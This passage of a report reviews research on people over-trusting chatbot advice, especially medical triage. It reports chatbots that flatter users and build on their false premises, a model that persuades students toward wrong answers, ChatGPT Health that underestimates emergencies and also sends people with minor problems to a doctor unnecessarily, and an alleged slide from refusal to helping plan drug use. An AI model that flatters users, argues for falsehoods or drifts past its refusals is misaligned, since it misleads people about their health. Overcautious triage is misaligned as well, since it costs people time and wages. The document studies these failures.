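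Having an answer available also changes whether people answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the AI advice was almost always wrong.

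In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask an AI system declined 6%. The third experiment also measured confidence, which rose from about 30 to 76 when AI was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Money made a modest difference. Some participants in the third experiment earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. They asked for advice slightly less often, on 4.9 questions out of six instead of 5.4, and got 17% right, compared with 33% for people with the same incentive and no AI. In the last experiment, the advice appeared unrequested, much like the AI summary above search results. Without money at stake, the share of declined questions still fell from 35% to 1%.

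Only ten cents was at stake in the experiments, and people may be more careful when their health is involved, as with a heart tablet. The researchers also used a model that failed on nearly all of the questions, while some stronger models often got most of them right. The experiments therefore show how people treat wrong answers, but not how often they encounter them.

People in these studies may be deferring to machines as such, or they may simply find the text convincing. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) separated the two explanations in *Objection Overruled!*, using legal advice. They wrote 18 short cases about UK traffic, planning and property law, and collected answers from lawyers and ChatGPT. A hundred lay people rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

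Half of the participants didn't know who had written each answer. They rated the AI's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' advice 6.74, and a repeat with 78 new people found a similar gap, 7.08 against 6.82. The other half saw each answer labeled with its source, and their ratings of 7.42 and 7.30 were too close to show a preference. So people liked the AI's advice because of how it read, and knowing that a machine had written it didn't make it more attractive.

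Other results suggest that people do defer to machines. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also describes research in which just knowing that advice came from an AI system could trigger overreliance in risky decisions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advisers with human ones and found that participants followed the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%. But the human advisers were other participants who wrote their own messages, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the AI's status as a machine from the effect of its skill at arguing. The evidence that people fall for persuasive text is stronger than the evidence that they defer to machines. This distinction makes little difference to people using AI at home, who encounter both influences together.

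### Agreement with what the user already believes

One of the traffic cases that Schneiders and colleagues used came from someone whose father had received a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated that name as if it were correct and explained that the section prohibits unnecessary obstruction of the road. The lawyer presumed the notice referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which concerns breaches of local traffic orders, and answered on that basis. The lawyer's answer is more useful, but it begins by telling the reader that he has probably made a mistake.

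*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) treats this as the most worrying outcome for people without a lawyer. They often describe their problem in everyday words or start from a popular misconception, and the model may accept the mistake and build on it. The paper predicts that this will be common but doesn't measure how often it happens.

A chatbot's agreement feels like a second opinion, but it is worth much less than one if the chatbot would have agreed anyway. In a hypothetical example, a tenant thinks there is a 50% chance that her landlord had to return her deposit within ten days, and asks, "He had to return it within ten days, didn't he?" If the chatbot agrees with 95% of true suggestions and only 5% of false ones, its "yes" should raise her estimate to 95%. If it agrees with 95% of true suggestions and 60% of false ones, she sees the same friendly reply, but it should raise her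 estimate only to 61%, because 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) is about 0.61.

Experiments probably understate this problem. The switch fraction counts only people who change their minds, so it misses users who already held the wrong belief and become more certain of it and more likely to act on it. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, but this is a correlation across conversations, and the assistant may have flattered people who were already inclined to agree.

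### Errors that a lay reader can't see

Reading an answer carefully only helps you catch a mistake if you know enough to spot it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, used GPT-3 to answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. Four physicians rated the GPT-3 answers for accuracy, and the team classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low.

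In the main experiment, 96 lay people each read ten answers without knowing where they came from. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers, and 81% of the doctors' answers. The difference between the last two was small enough to be due to chance, so participants didn't clearly prefer the low-accuracy AI answers to the doctors', but they didn't rate them lower either. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy AI advice (3.85 out of 5) as the doctors' advice (3.68).

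The doctors' answers may have been easy to beat. Some were terse or full of typing errors, and readers found them harder to understand. "Low accuracy" also included answers that the physicians were unsure about. The participants only imagined being the patient and read a single reply, while the Oxford trial in the next section let people have a whole conversation. GPT-3 is an old model, but this matters less because the experiment tested whether lay readers notice weak medical advice, and newer models' mistakes are probably no easier to notice.

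Many errors are also smaller than people expect. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) analysed 59 expert-confirmed errors in AI answers about heart treatment. In 42% of them the model gave a wrong numerical threshold, and in another 24% it got the strength or logic of a recommendation wrong. Only 10% involved an invented attribution. A reader who has heard about fake citations might check that the guideline exists and then trust the answer, even if it gives the wrong blood-pressure limit.

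Software doesn't fully solve this either. An automatic checker in the same study flagged 606 passages, and 235 of those flags were wrong. Someone who asks a second AI system to check a chatbot's answer might well get similar false alarms.

Other answers would be correct at a different time or place. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the most sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A woman in Glasgow who reads the English rule has no reason to look further unless she already knows that Scotland has its own.

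### When a check is worth its cost

Even people who suspect an error don't always look into it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 77 people wrote summaries, planned trips and answered quizzes with a chatbot that the researchers had loaded with plausible falsehoods. The people who relied on it most skipped the task instructions, pasted in whole paragraphs, and sometimes accepted a false statement after hesitating over it.

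Checking takes time, and it isn't always worth it. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *e* the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that the check catches a wrong answer, and *L* the loss if nobody catches it. On average a check saves *e* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

*c* < *e* × *d* × *L*

Suppose a chatbot tells you that your travel insurance covers a hired scooter. There is a 2% chance that this is wrong, a call to the insurer would catch the error 80% of the time, and the call takes time you value at $5. If an error would cost you $1,000, calling saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $16 on average, so the call is worth making. If an error would cost you only $200, calling saves $3.20 on average, which is less than the $5. The call is worth making when an error would cost you more than $312.50.

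Someone who follows this rule will sometimes act on a wrong answer even though skipping the check was the right decision, so people who skip checks aren't necessarily being lazy. The rule assumes that you can put a price on the loss, that you don't mind risk, and that catching the error prevents all of the damage. It also needs a realistic value for *d*, because a check such as asking the same chatbot "are you sure?" takes almost no effort but may catch almost no errors.

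The trouble is that users have to guess *e* and *L*, and they have good reasons to guess badly.

People may judge *e* by how the answer sounds, which was barely better than guessing in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Or they may judge it by the chatbot's overall error rate, which can lead them to the wrong decision even if they know it exactly. Suppose 95% of questions are common ones with an error rate of 0.5%, and the other 5% are unusual ones with an error rate of 30%. The overall rate is about 2%, so someone relying on it would make the call when $1,000 is at stake and skip it when $200 is. But for a common question with $1,000 at stake, the call saves only $4 on average, so it isn't worth making. For an unusual question with $200 at stake, it saves $48, so it is worth making.

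Experience doesn't reliably teach people whether to trust an assistant. Jones and colleagues had people talk to an assistant that was always right or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Ordinary users rarely get prompt feedback. The effects of bad dietary advice may take years to appear, and a failed job application could have failed for many reasons.

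*L* is hard to estimate for a different reason. The man with the heart tablet thought he was risking another bad night. He needed the answer to his question to know that he was risking a fall. The loss can also affect someone else, as it did when the woman pasted in her mother's hospital letter, and the person deciding whether to check may then hardly feel it.

### How often current models are wrong

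Published error rates range from almost zero to more than half, mostly because they measure different things, so nobody can give users a single rate to put into the rule.

Figures from real conversations are the most relevant to ordinary users. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, shows the share of responses with at least one major false claim. It was 4.8% for GPT-5 in its slower "thinking" mode, 11.6% for the faster version, 20.6% for the older GPT-4o and 22.0% for o3. In later tests reported by Aigazine, the share was 7.3% for thinking-mode GPT-5, slightly higher at 8.8% for its replacement, GPT-5.1, and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5's rate was higher in the later tests than at launch, presumably because OpenAI changed the prompts or the grading, so it's only safe to compare models within one test.

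Hallucination rates can be much higher on tests with hard questions. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted in *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), found rates between 22% and 94% across 26 leading models. But *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that an unreleased Google model scored 4.2% in November 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis. That was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

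AA-Omniscience calculates a model's hallucination rate by dividing its wrong answers by all the questions it failed to answer correctly, including those where it responded that it didn't know. If a model answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly, gives false answers to 25 and declines the other 25, its hallucination rate is 50%, although only a quarter of its replies were false. If it instead gives two false answers and declines 48, the rate is 4%. A low rate therefore means that a model usually declines to answer the questions it doesn't get right.

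AI models have improved quickly in some fields. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models on questions about stroke care. The seven models from October 2025 gave between one and nine hallucinated answers each. Of the nine models tested in June 2026, five gave none and the others gave one or two. Three of the nine still made one critical mistake each, including a model with no hallucinations. Financial questions seem to be harder. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that major models failed to answer 57% of financial questions correctly.

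Error rates are clearly falling overall, but a user who asks an unusual question can still face a rate many times higher than the headline figure.

### Do better models mean less harm?

Weidinger and colleagues warned that a more accurate model could be more hazardous, because people would rely on it more. People may also ask it more questions. The numbers in this table are hypothetical and based on the assumption that acting on any wrong answer does harm.

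| Case | Questions | Wrong answers | Share of wrong answers acted on | Harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 1,000,000 | 5% | 60% | 30,000 |
| Better model | 1,000,000 | 2% | 90% | 18,000 |
| Better model, three times the use | 3,000,000 | 2% | 90% | 54,000 |

The better model is safer per question, even though its users check much less. Less checking alone could never cancel out this improvement, because even if people acted on every wrong answer from the better model, a million questions would produce only 20,000 harmful acts. Total harm rises in the last row because people ask more questions. It could also rise if they started to ask about more dangerous things, a possibility the table leaves out. The last row includes 2.94 million correct answers, and a fair assessment would also count the good those did.

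People may check answers less as models improve, but this is less certain. The closest evidence comes from the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which 123 students discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with GPT-4.5, which has since been retired. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. For each student, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations, and the student learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, the model always argued against the student's own answer.

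When that fifth argument was for a false answer, the assistant persuaded 96% of the students who had seen a perfect record and 71% of those who had seen a mixed one. This fits the idea that reliability leads to overreliance, but the groups had only 24 and 21 people, respectively. When the team included cases where the assistant argued for the true answer, the two groups clearly differed in how far their confidence moved, but not in how many people switched answers. Each student had also felt unsure about their fifth question, which makes persuasion easier.

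Taken together, the experiments suggest that people tended to rely heavily on the assistant from the start, and relied on it less only after they saw it make mistakes. A better model makes fewer visible mistakes, so it gives people fewer reasons to become careful. That could keep reliance high without raising it much. If people already act on 80% of wrong answers, as they did in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, a better model can raise that figure by at most 20 percentage points.

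These students also weren't allowed to look anything up, so the experiment measured whether they believed the assistant but couldn't show whether they would have checked its answers at home. A study would have to follow the same users through several generations of models to settle the question.

The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that more capable systems produce more convincing mistakes. In the checking rule, *e* and *d* then both fall, which makes a check less worthwhile. With an error rate of 0.2% and a check that catches only half of the errors, a $5 check is worthwhile only when at least $5,000 is at stake. A user might therefore be sensible to stop checking, but then no check would catch a rare error.

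### Rejecting correct advice

People also rely on AI too little. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to users overestimating their own ability, distrusting a system after seeing it fail, or disliking automation in general. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants could overrule the model on multiple-choice questions. When they did, their answers were slightly less accurate than the model's (33% correct versus 39%).

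Knowing that an answer came from an AI seems to affect how experts judge it too. Shekar and colleagues asked physicians to compare the GPT-3 answers with the doctors' answers. Six physicians who didn't know the source rated the two sets about equally. Three who did know rated the AI answers as less accurate, weaker and less complete. However, the two groups were different people, and there were only nine physicians in total.

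People who avoid AI altogether also miss out on its correct answers. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, correct advice raised accuracy by 25 points and wrong advice lowered it by 15. At those rates, consulting the chatbot improves average accuracy if it is right more than 37.5% of the time, even for people who follow it as uncritically as those participants did. It may need to be right more often in medicine and law, where one wrong answer can do more harm than several right ones can undo.

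This makes it hard to judge a warning that tells people to trust AI less. The better model in the table gives 980,000 right answers to a million questions. Suppose a warning halves the harmful acts, from 18,000 to 9,000, but also leads people to ignore another 5% of the right answers, or 49,000. The warning does more good than harm only if a harmful act is more than about 5.4 times as bad as ignoring a right answer. This is surely true of the sleeping remedy, since a man who ignores a correct "yes, you can take both" loses a night's sleep, while a man who follows a wrong one may break his wrist. But if a chatbot correctly tells a woman with chest pain to go to hospital, and she ignores it because she has heard that chatbots make things up, she could come to far more harm than either man.

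## What happens when people follow a chatbot's medical advice?

Most of the experiments on overreliance gave people a finished answer and recorded what they did with it. A sick person at home must first decide which symptoms to mention and describe them, then use the reply to decide, for example, whether to go to hospital or go back to bed. Any of these steps can go wrong, even if the chatbot has extensive medical knowledge.

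### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone at home with symptoms, adding details about diet, habits and medical history that might or might not matter. The underlying conditions included a common cold, pneumonia, a clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The doctors revised each scenario until all three agreed which of five actions was best: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions a patient in each scenario should consider.

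The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups talked to a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) for as long as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses. Participants chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

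For comparison, the team also gave the complete scenarios straight to the models, with no human in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right course of action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

When tested without human users, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%.

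The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one a little under half the time. It was also more likely to name the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. The groups did not clearly differ in how well they chose a course of action. Every group did better than the 20% expected from random guessing, but most people still chose wrongly, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

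Choosing the right course of action matters more for safety than naming the condition, though the drop from 94.9% to 34.5% in naming it got most of the attention. A woman with bleeding around her brain needs to get to hospital, whether or not she knows what the condition is called. The models outperformed their users by only about 12 percentage points on the course of action, because the models weren't very good at choosing it either. Even if every participant had copied the model's best answer, about 44% of them would have chosen wrongly.

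Newer models have replaced the three used in the trial, which ran from August to October 2024. The participants were healthy people who were paid £2.25, so none of them were in pain or frightened. Real patients might try harder, or be too ill to try at all.

### Where the conversations broke down

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those users added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine didn't. The man with the sleeping remedy made the same mistake by not mentioning his other tablets. It is hard to blame people for this, since learning which symptoms matter is a large part of medical training.

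The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single phrase, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. One model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

In the most alarming example, two people with the brain haemorrhage scenario received different advice. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes one of them, who told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room. The other person sent a very similar message and was correctly advised to seek emergency care. The difference in wording changed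 the advice, and neither person could have known this.

Even when a model suggested the right condition, participants often didn't choose it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were hardly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. One explained a choice by writing "the AI seemed pretty confident", which fits Steyvers and colleagues' findings on wording. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the answers they got.

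Some users did much better. A few steered the model away from a mistake, and one apparently held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it later.

A rough calculation shows how much was lost at each stage. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, and at most 34.5% of final answers included one, so people kept a correct suggestion about half of the time. Now imagine a better model that always extracts the full story and mentions a relevant condition 95% of the time. If people still kept only half of its correct suggestions, about 48% of them would name a relevant condition, which is roughly what the control group achieved with a search engine. (The calculation assumes that nobody thought of a relevant condition without the model's help. If some people did, the share they kept was even lower.)

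The tests that developers usually run would not have revealed this problem. The researchers collected 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. They also tried using GPT-4o to play the patient. The simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and behaved much too consistently. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford lab, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI "has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it".

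### Do newer models do better?

One remedy is to let the chatbot lead the interview, as a doctor would. In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this on people with real symptoms by randomly assigning 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini models. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Some of these used the standard questions that medical students learn, and others used questions the model chose.

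About 1,200 participants also reported a diagnosis from a health professional. The researchers counted the chatbot as accurate if that diagnosis was among its top five. The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. It made little difference whether the questions came from the medical textbook or from the model. In a blinded comparison on 517 cases, the chatbots' lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations.

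This is good evidence from real illness that asking questions helps. The win over doctors means less than it seems to, because those doctors could only read a transcript and couldn't examine or question the patient. Fewer than one participant in ten reported a diagnosis. A correct diagnosis somewhere in a list of five is also the kind of help that people in the Oxford trial often failed to use.

The chatbot also has to interview the patient, and current models often don't. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested three models chosen to approximate what people get from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). They wrote four cases that start with a vague message and become more worrying later. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions.

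One case began with a misspelled message about vomiting and possible food poisoning. All three models replied with home care advice and a list of warning signs, but none asked about long-term illness or regular medication. The patient turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin, which together with the other symptoms suggested ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A reader who stopped after the advice about toast and bananas would not have found this out. The models handled chest pain much better, opening with emergency warnings and questions, presumably because "chest hurt" sounds more dangerous than an upset stomach.

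The researchers then added a short instruction telling the model to ask the most important questions first, challenge risky plans, recommend the right level of care and write a summary for a clinician. Without the instruction, the models gave advice before asking questions in 9 of the 12 combinations; with it, they never did. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply, so the instruction changed the order of the conversation more reliably than its content. Even without the instruction, the models challenged dangerous plans in 8 of 9 cases once the patient had stated them. This was a small demonstration, with four invented cases and one run of each, and some early advice is harmless. Still, a deployer could add such an instruction without waiting for a better model.

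Models also seem to have become better at judging how urgently someone needs care, though the evidence is mixed. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three recent models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended the right level of care in 77% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 71% and Grok 4.1 in 63%. For high-risk cases, they recommended less urgent care than needed in 4, 8 and 11 out of 50 responses, respectively. But *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 older and newer ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement with newer versions. The best model, o1-mini, reached 78% accuracy, and the newer ones were only slightly better than laypeople.

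Better models can therefore close some of the gap that the Oxford trial found. They can improve on the trial's models, which chose the right course of action only 56% of the time when tested without users. They can also get much of the information that users leave out, if developers or deployers make them ask for it. It is less clear that they can fix what goes wrong after the model makes the right suggestion. A single clear recommendation would probably help more than a longer list of correct possibilities, but that is a product design decision that has little to do with the model's medical knowledge.

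Other evidence of benefit comes from more controlled settings. Patients who used a symptom-checking platform were less uncertain afterwards and used health care more appropriately, according to research by Cotte and colleagues that Xi (2026) summarises on the site 2 Minute Medicine. Google has also tried its medical chatbot AMIE on patients with urgent concerns at a primary care clinic. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that the supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons.

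According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians corrected or added to as many as six of the conversations, and there was no comparison group. None of the 98 patients' conversations was stopped, which is encouraging, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. A person using a chatbot alone also has no physician watching.

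### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health service, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. The researchers ran each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether something like insurance stood in the way of care. Each time, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

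In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The widely reported figure that it misses 52% of emergencies comes from this result.

The 52% error rate comes from only two medical problems, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. The chatbot underestimated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. When the team separately tested stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the main artery, the chatbot missed the emergency in none of 128 responses. The error rate across all six conditions is 17%. Neither rate is an estimate of how often the service misses emergencies in real life, because both depend on which cases the researchers chose.

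The asthma responses are still disturbing. In one, the chatbot identified a mildly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient wasn't ventilating well, but discounted it, partly because he was "still speaking in full sentences".

Comments from friends and family also affected recommendations. In borderline cases, adding a comment raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. The effect was statistically strong, but the danger was modest because only slightly more than half of the changes were towards less urgent care and nearly all of the new recommendations were still medically acceptable.

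The findings on suicide risk seem more serious. ChatGPT Health can display a banner that links to a crisis line. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to one patient with suicidal thoughts, but in none of 16 responses after the researchers added normal blood results to the same story. Only four of the 14 versions of such cases ever triggered it, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

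OpenAI welcomed the research but objected to the method. A spokesperson said the service was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that one recommendation from a single message doesn't reflect normal use, Medical Economics reported. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI also described ChatGPT as a work in progress, with safety improvements to come, including in how it handles sensitive situations. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes the company's statement that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". That disclaimer is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own description of the feature, quoted by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which includes recommending how urgently to follow up with a clinician.

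An independent team has tested part of OpenAI's objection. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the original cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and varied the format. On the four emergency vignettes, the share of answers scored as not urgent enough changed a great deal:

| Format of the question and answer | Scored as not urgent enough |
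|---|---|
| Original wording and multiple-choice format | 17% |
| Original wording, answer in free text | 35% |
| Patient-style wording, answer in free text | 50% |
| Patient-style wording, answer as a single letter | 21% |

All the free-text errors in patient-style wording were in the category of seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers found that in these answers the models typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood reading was high. Reducing such a plan to one letter for scoring leaves out most of it. A physician who checked a sample of the answers without knowing their scores rated 20 of 23 as safe.

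The format can also push the result the other way. In an earlier set of cases that the team wrote, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in all 25 of its free-text answers, but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter.

So OpenAI is right that the 52% depends heavily on how the researchers asked. But this doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, since Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test the product itself and didn't study the suicide banner. Follow-up questions can also help or hurt. "Go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" is good advice for someone who owns a meter, reads that far and follows it. In the Oxford trial, people could send as many messages as they wanted, but conversing with the model produced worse results than giving it the complete scenario at once.

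### Documented and alleged harm

Trials with invented patients can't injure anyone, so evidence of injury has to come from case reports and courts. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-documented case, a 60-year-old man who had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him. He found plenty of advice about eating less sodium but none about chloride, so he decided to cut out chloride. He read in ChatGPT's answers that bromide could replace it, then bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

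He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and doctors held him involuntarily for psychiatric care. He recovered after about three weeks of treatment. According to *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap*, bromide can cause psychiatric disturbance, tremor and an unsteady walk. Doctors in the early 20th century knew bromide poisoning well because many medicines then contained bromide, but few doctors would expect to see it now.

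Nobody has published the man's conversation, and his doctors never saw it. When the doctors asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have received a correct answer about chemistry and read it as advice about food. In that case, the main fault in the output was the lack of a question about his purpose. If he had asked about his diet and received the same answer, it would have been plainly wrong. OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, under which ChatGPT is not for treating any health condition and doesn't replace professional advice.

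In 2026, plaintiffs filed three lawsuits over ChatGPT's advice, one concerning Sam Nelson in May, one concerning Scott Winters in July and one concerning Bowen Wan in October. A complaint's claims about a chatbot are allegations, and plaintiffs choose which messages to quote.

The news site SFGATE had already made Nelson's story public in January, when it described chat logs that his mother had shared. According to its account, Nelson, a student in California, first asked ChatGPT about a recreational drug in late 2023, when he was 18, and it refused to help. Over the next 18 months he kept asking about drugs, as well as homework and other topics. The replies allegedly became increasingly accommodating, until the chatbot was helping him plan his drug use. He died of an overdose in 2025. OpenAI called his death heartbreaking and said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests or handle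 them safely, and to encourage people to seek help.

The bromide case and Nelson's differ in how they might have been prevented. The man who took bromide apparently needed only one piece of information, and a single check, such as asking a pharmacist or searching for "sodium bromide poisoning", could have stopped him. He had three months to make that check.

If the account of Nelson's chats is accurate, no single reply explains what happened to him. The chatbot refused his first request, so a tester who sent only that message would have concluded that the safeguard worked. Each later answer built on earlier ones, so a plan that would have looked reckless on the first day could seem like a small step. Nearly all experiments on medical advice use one message or one short conversation, so they would not detect this gradual change.

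False reassurance is harder for doctors to trace than advice that leads someone to swallow something. The clearest example is the Oxford participant with the stiff neck, although nobody was actually ill. If a man stays in bed because a chatbot suggested a migraine, there is no purchase or blood level to find, and he might have stayed in bed anyway. Reassurance also removes the motive to check, so a patient wrongly told to rest will not see a doctor until she gets worse. Had she been wrongly told to go to hospital, a doctor there could soon have corrected the mistake.

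Harm from delayed care is hard to prove in any single case and probably easy to undercount. To show that the chatbot caused the harm, someone has to establish that the patient would otherwise have sought help in time and that earlier help would have changed the outcome. The chatbot's role was much easier to establish in the case report on bromide, because people hardly ever season food with sodium bromide by accident.

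### Compared with what people do otherwise

People misjudged their symptoms long before chatbots existed. In the Oxford trial, the control group could use the internet but still chose the wrong course of action more often than not, and underestimated urgency as the chatbot users did. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes online information about symptoms as fragmented and inconsistent, with search results that can put rare and frightening diseases first. A chatbot can at least combine the sources into one answer and respond to questions about it.

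Whether following a chatbot's advice helps depends heavily on what the person would have done instead. Suppose 100 people have symptoms that need urgent attention, and a chatbot gives acceptable advice to 84 of them, which was ChatGPT-5.5's rate for high-risk breathing problems. If all of them follow the advice, and only 50 would have recognised the urgency on their own, the chatbot gets 34 more people to care. But if they would otherwise have phoned a nurse who gets 95 out of 100 right, 11 fewer people get the care they need. The 50 and the 95 are invented, and the Oxford results suggest that many people wouldn't follow the advice correctly.

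Many people don't have a nurse to phone. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Digital Health Insights, about 70% of health conversations on its service take place outside normal clinic hours, and more than 580,000 messages a week come from places over 30 minutes from a hospital. The figures don't show whether these people had another option or got good answers. But Girish Nadkarni, the senior author of the study that criticised ChatGPT Health, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because access to health care is limited.

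Sometimes a chatbot gets people to a doctor sooner. *More than Decision Support* (2026) is a diary study of how patients in China used language models while seeking care. One woman consulted two models. Both treated her problem as serious and recommended an immediate ear examination, and she promptly went for one. Others used chatbots to compare surgical options or to follow up after an operation, in a system where appointments at large public hospitals are short and patients may see a different doctor each time. A diary study can't show how common such successes are, but courts and incident databases wouldn't record them at all.

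An overcautious chatbot also causes problems for people without a doctor. In the Mount Sinai study, ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 65% of responses to minor problems, usually a scheduled appointment with a doctor. An unnecessary appointment is an inconvenience for someone with good insurance, but it may be an expensive mistake for someone who would lose a day's wages to get there. If there is no doctor to see, the advice doesn't help.

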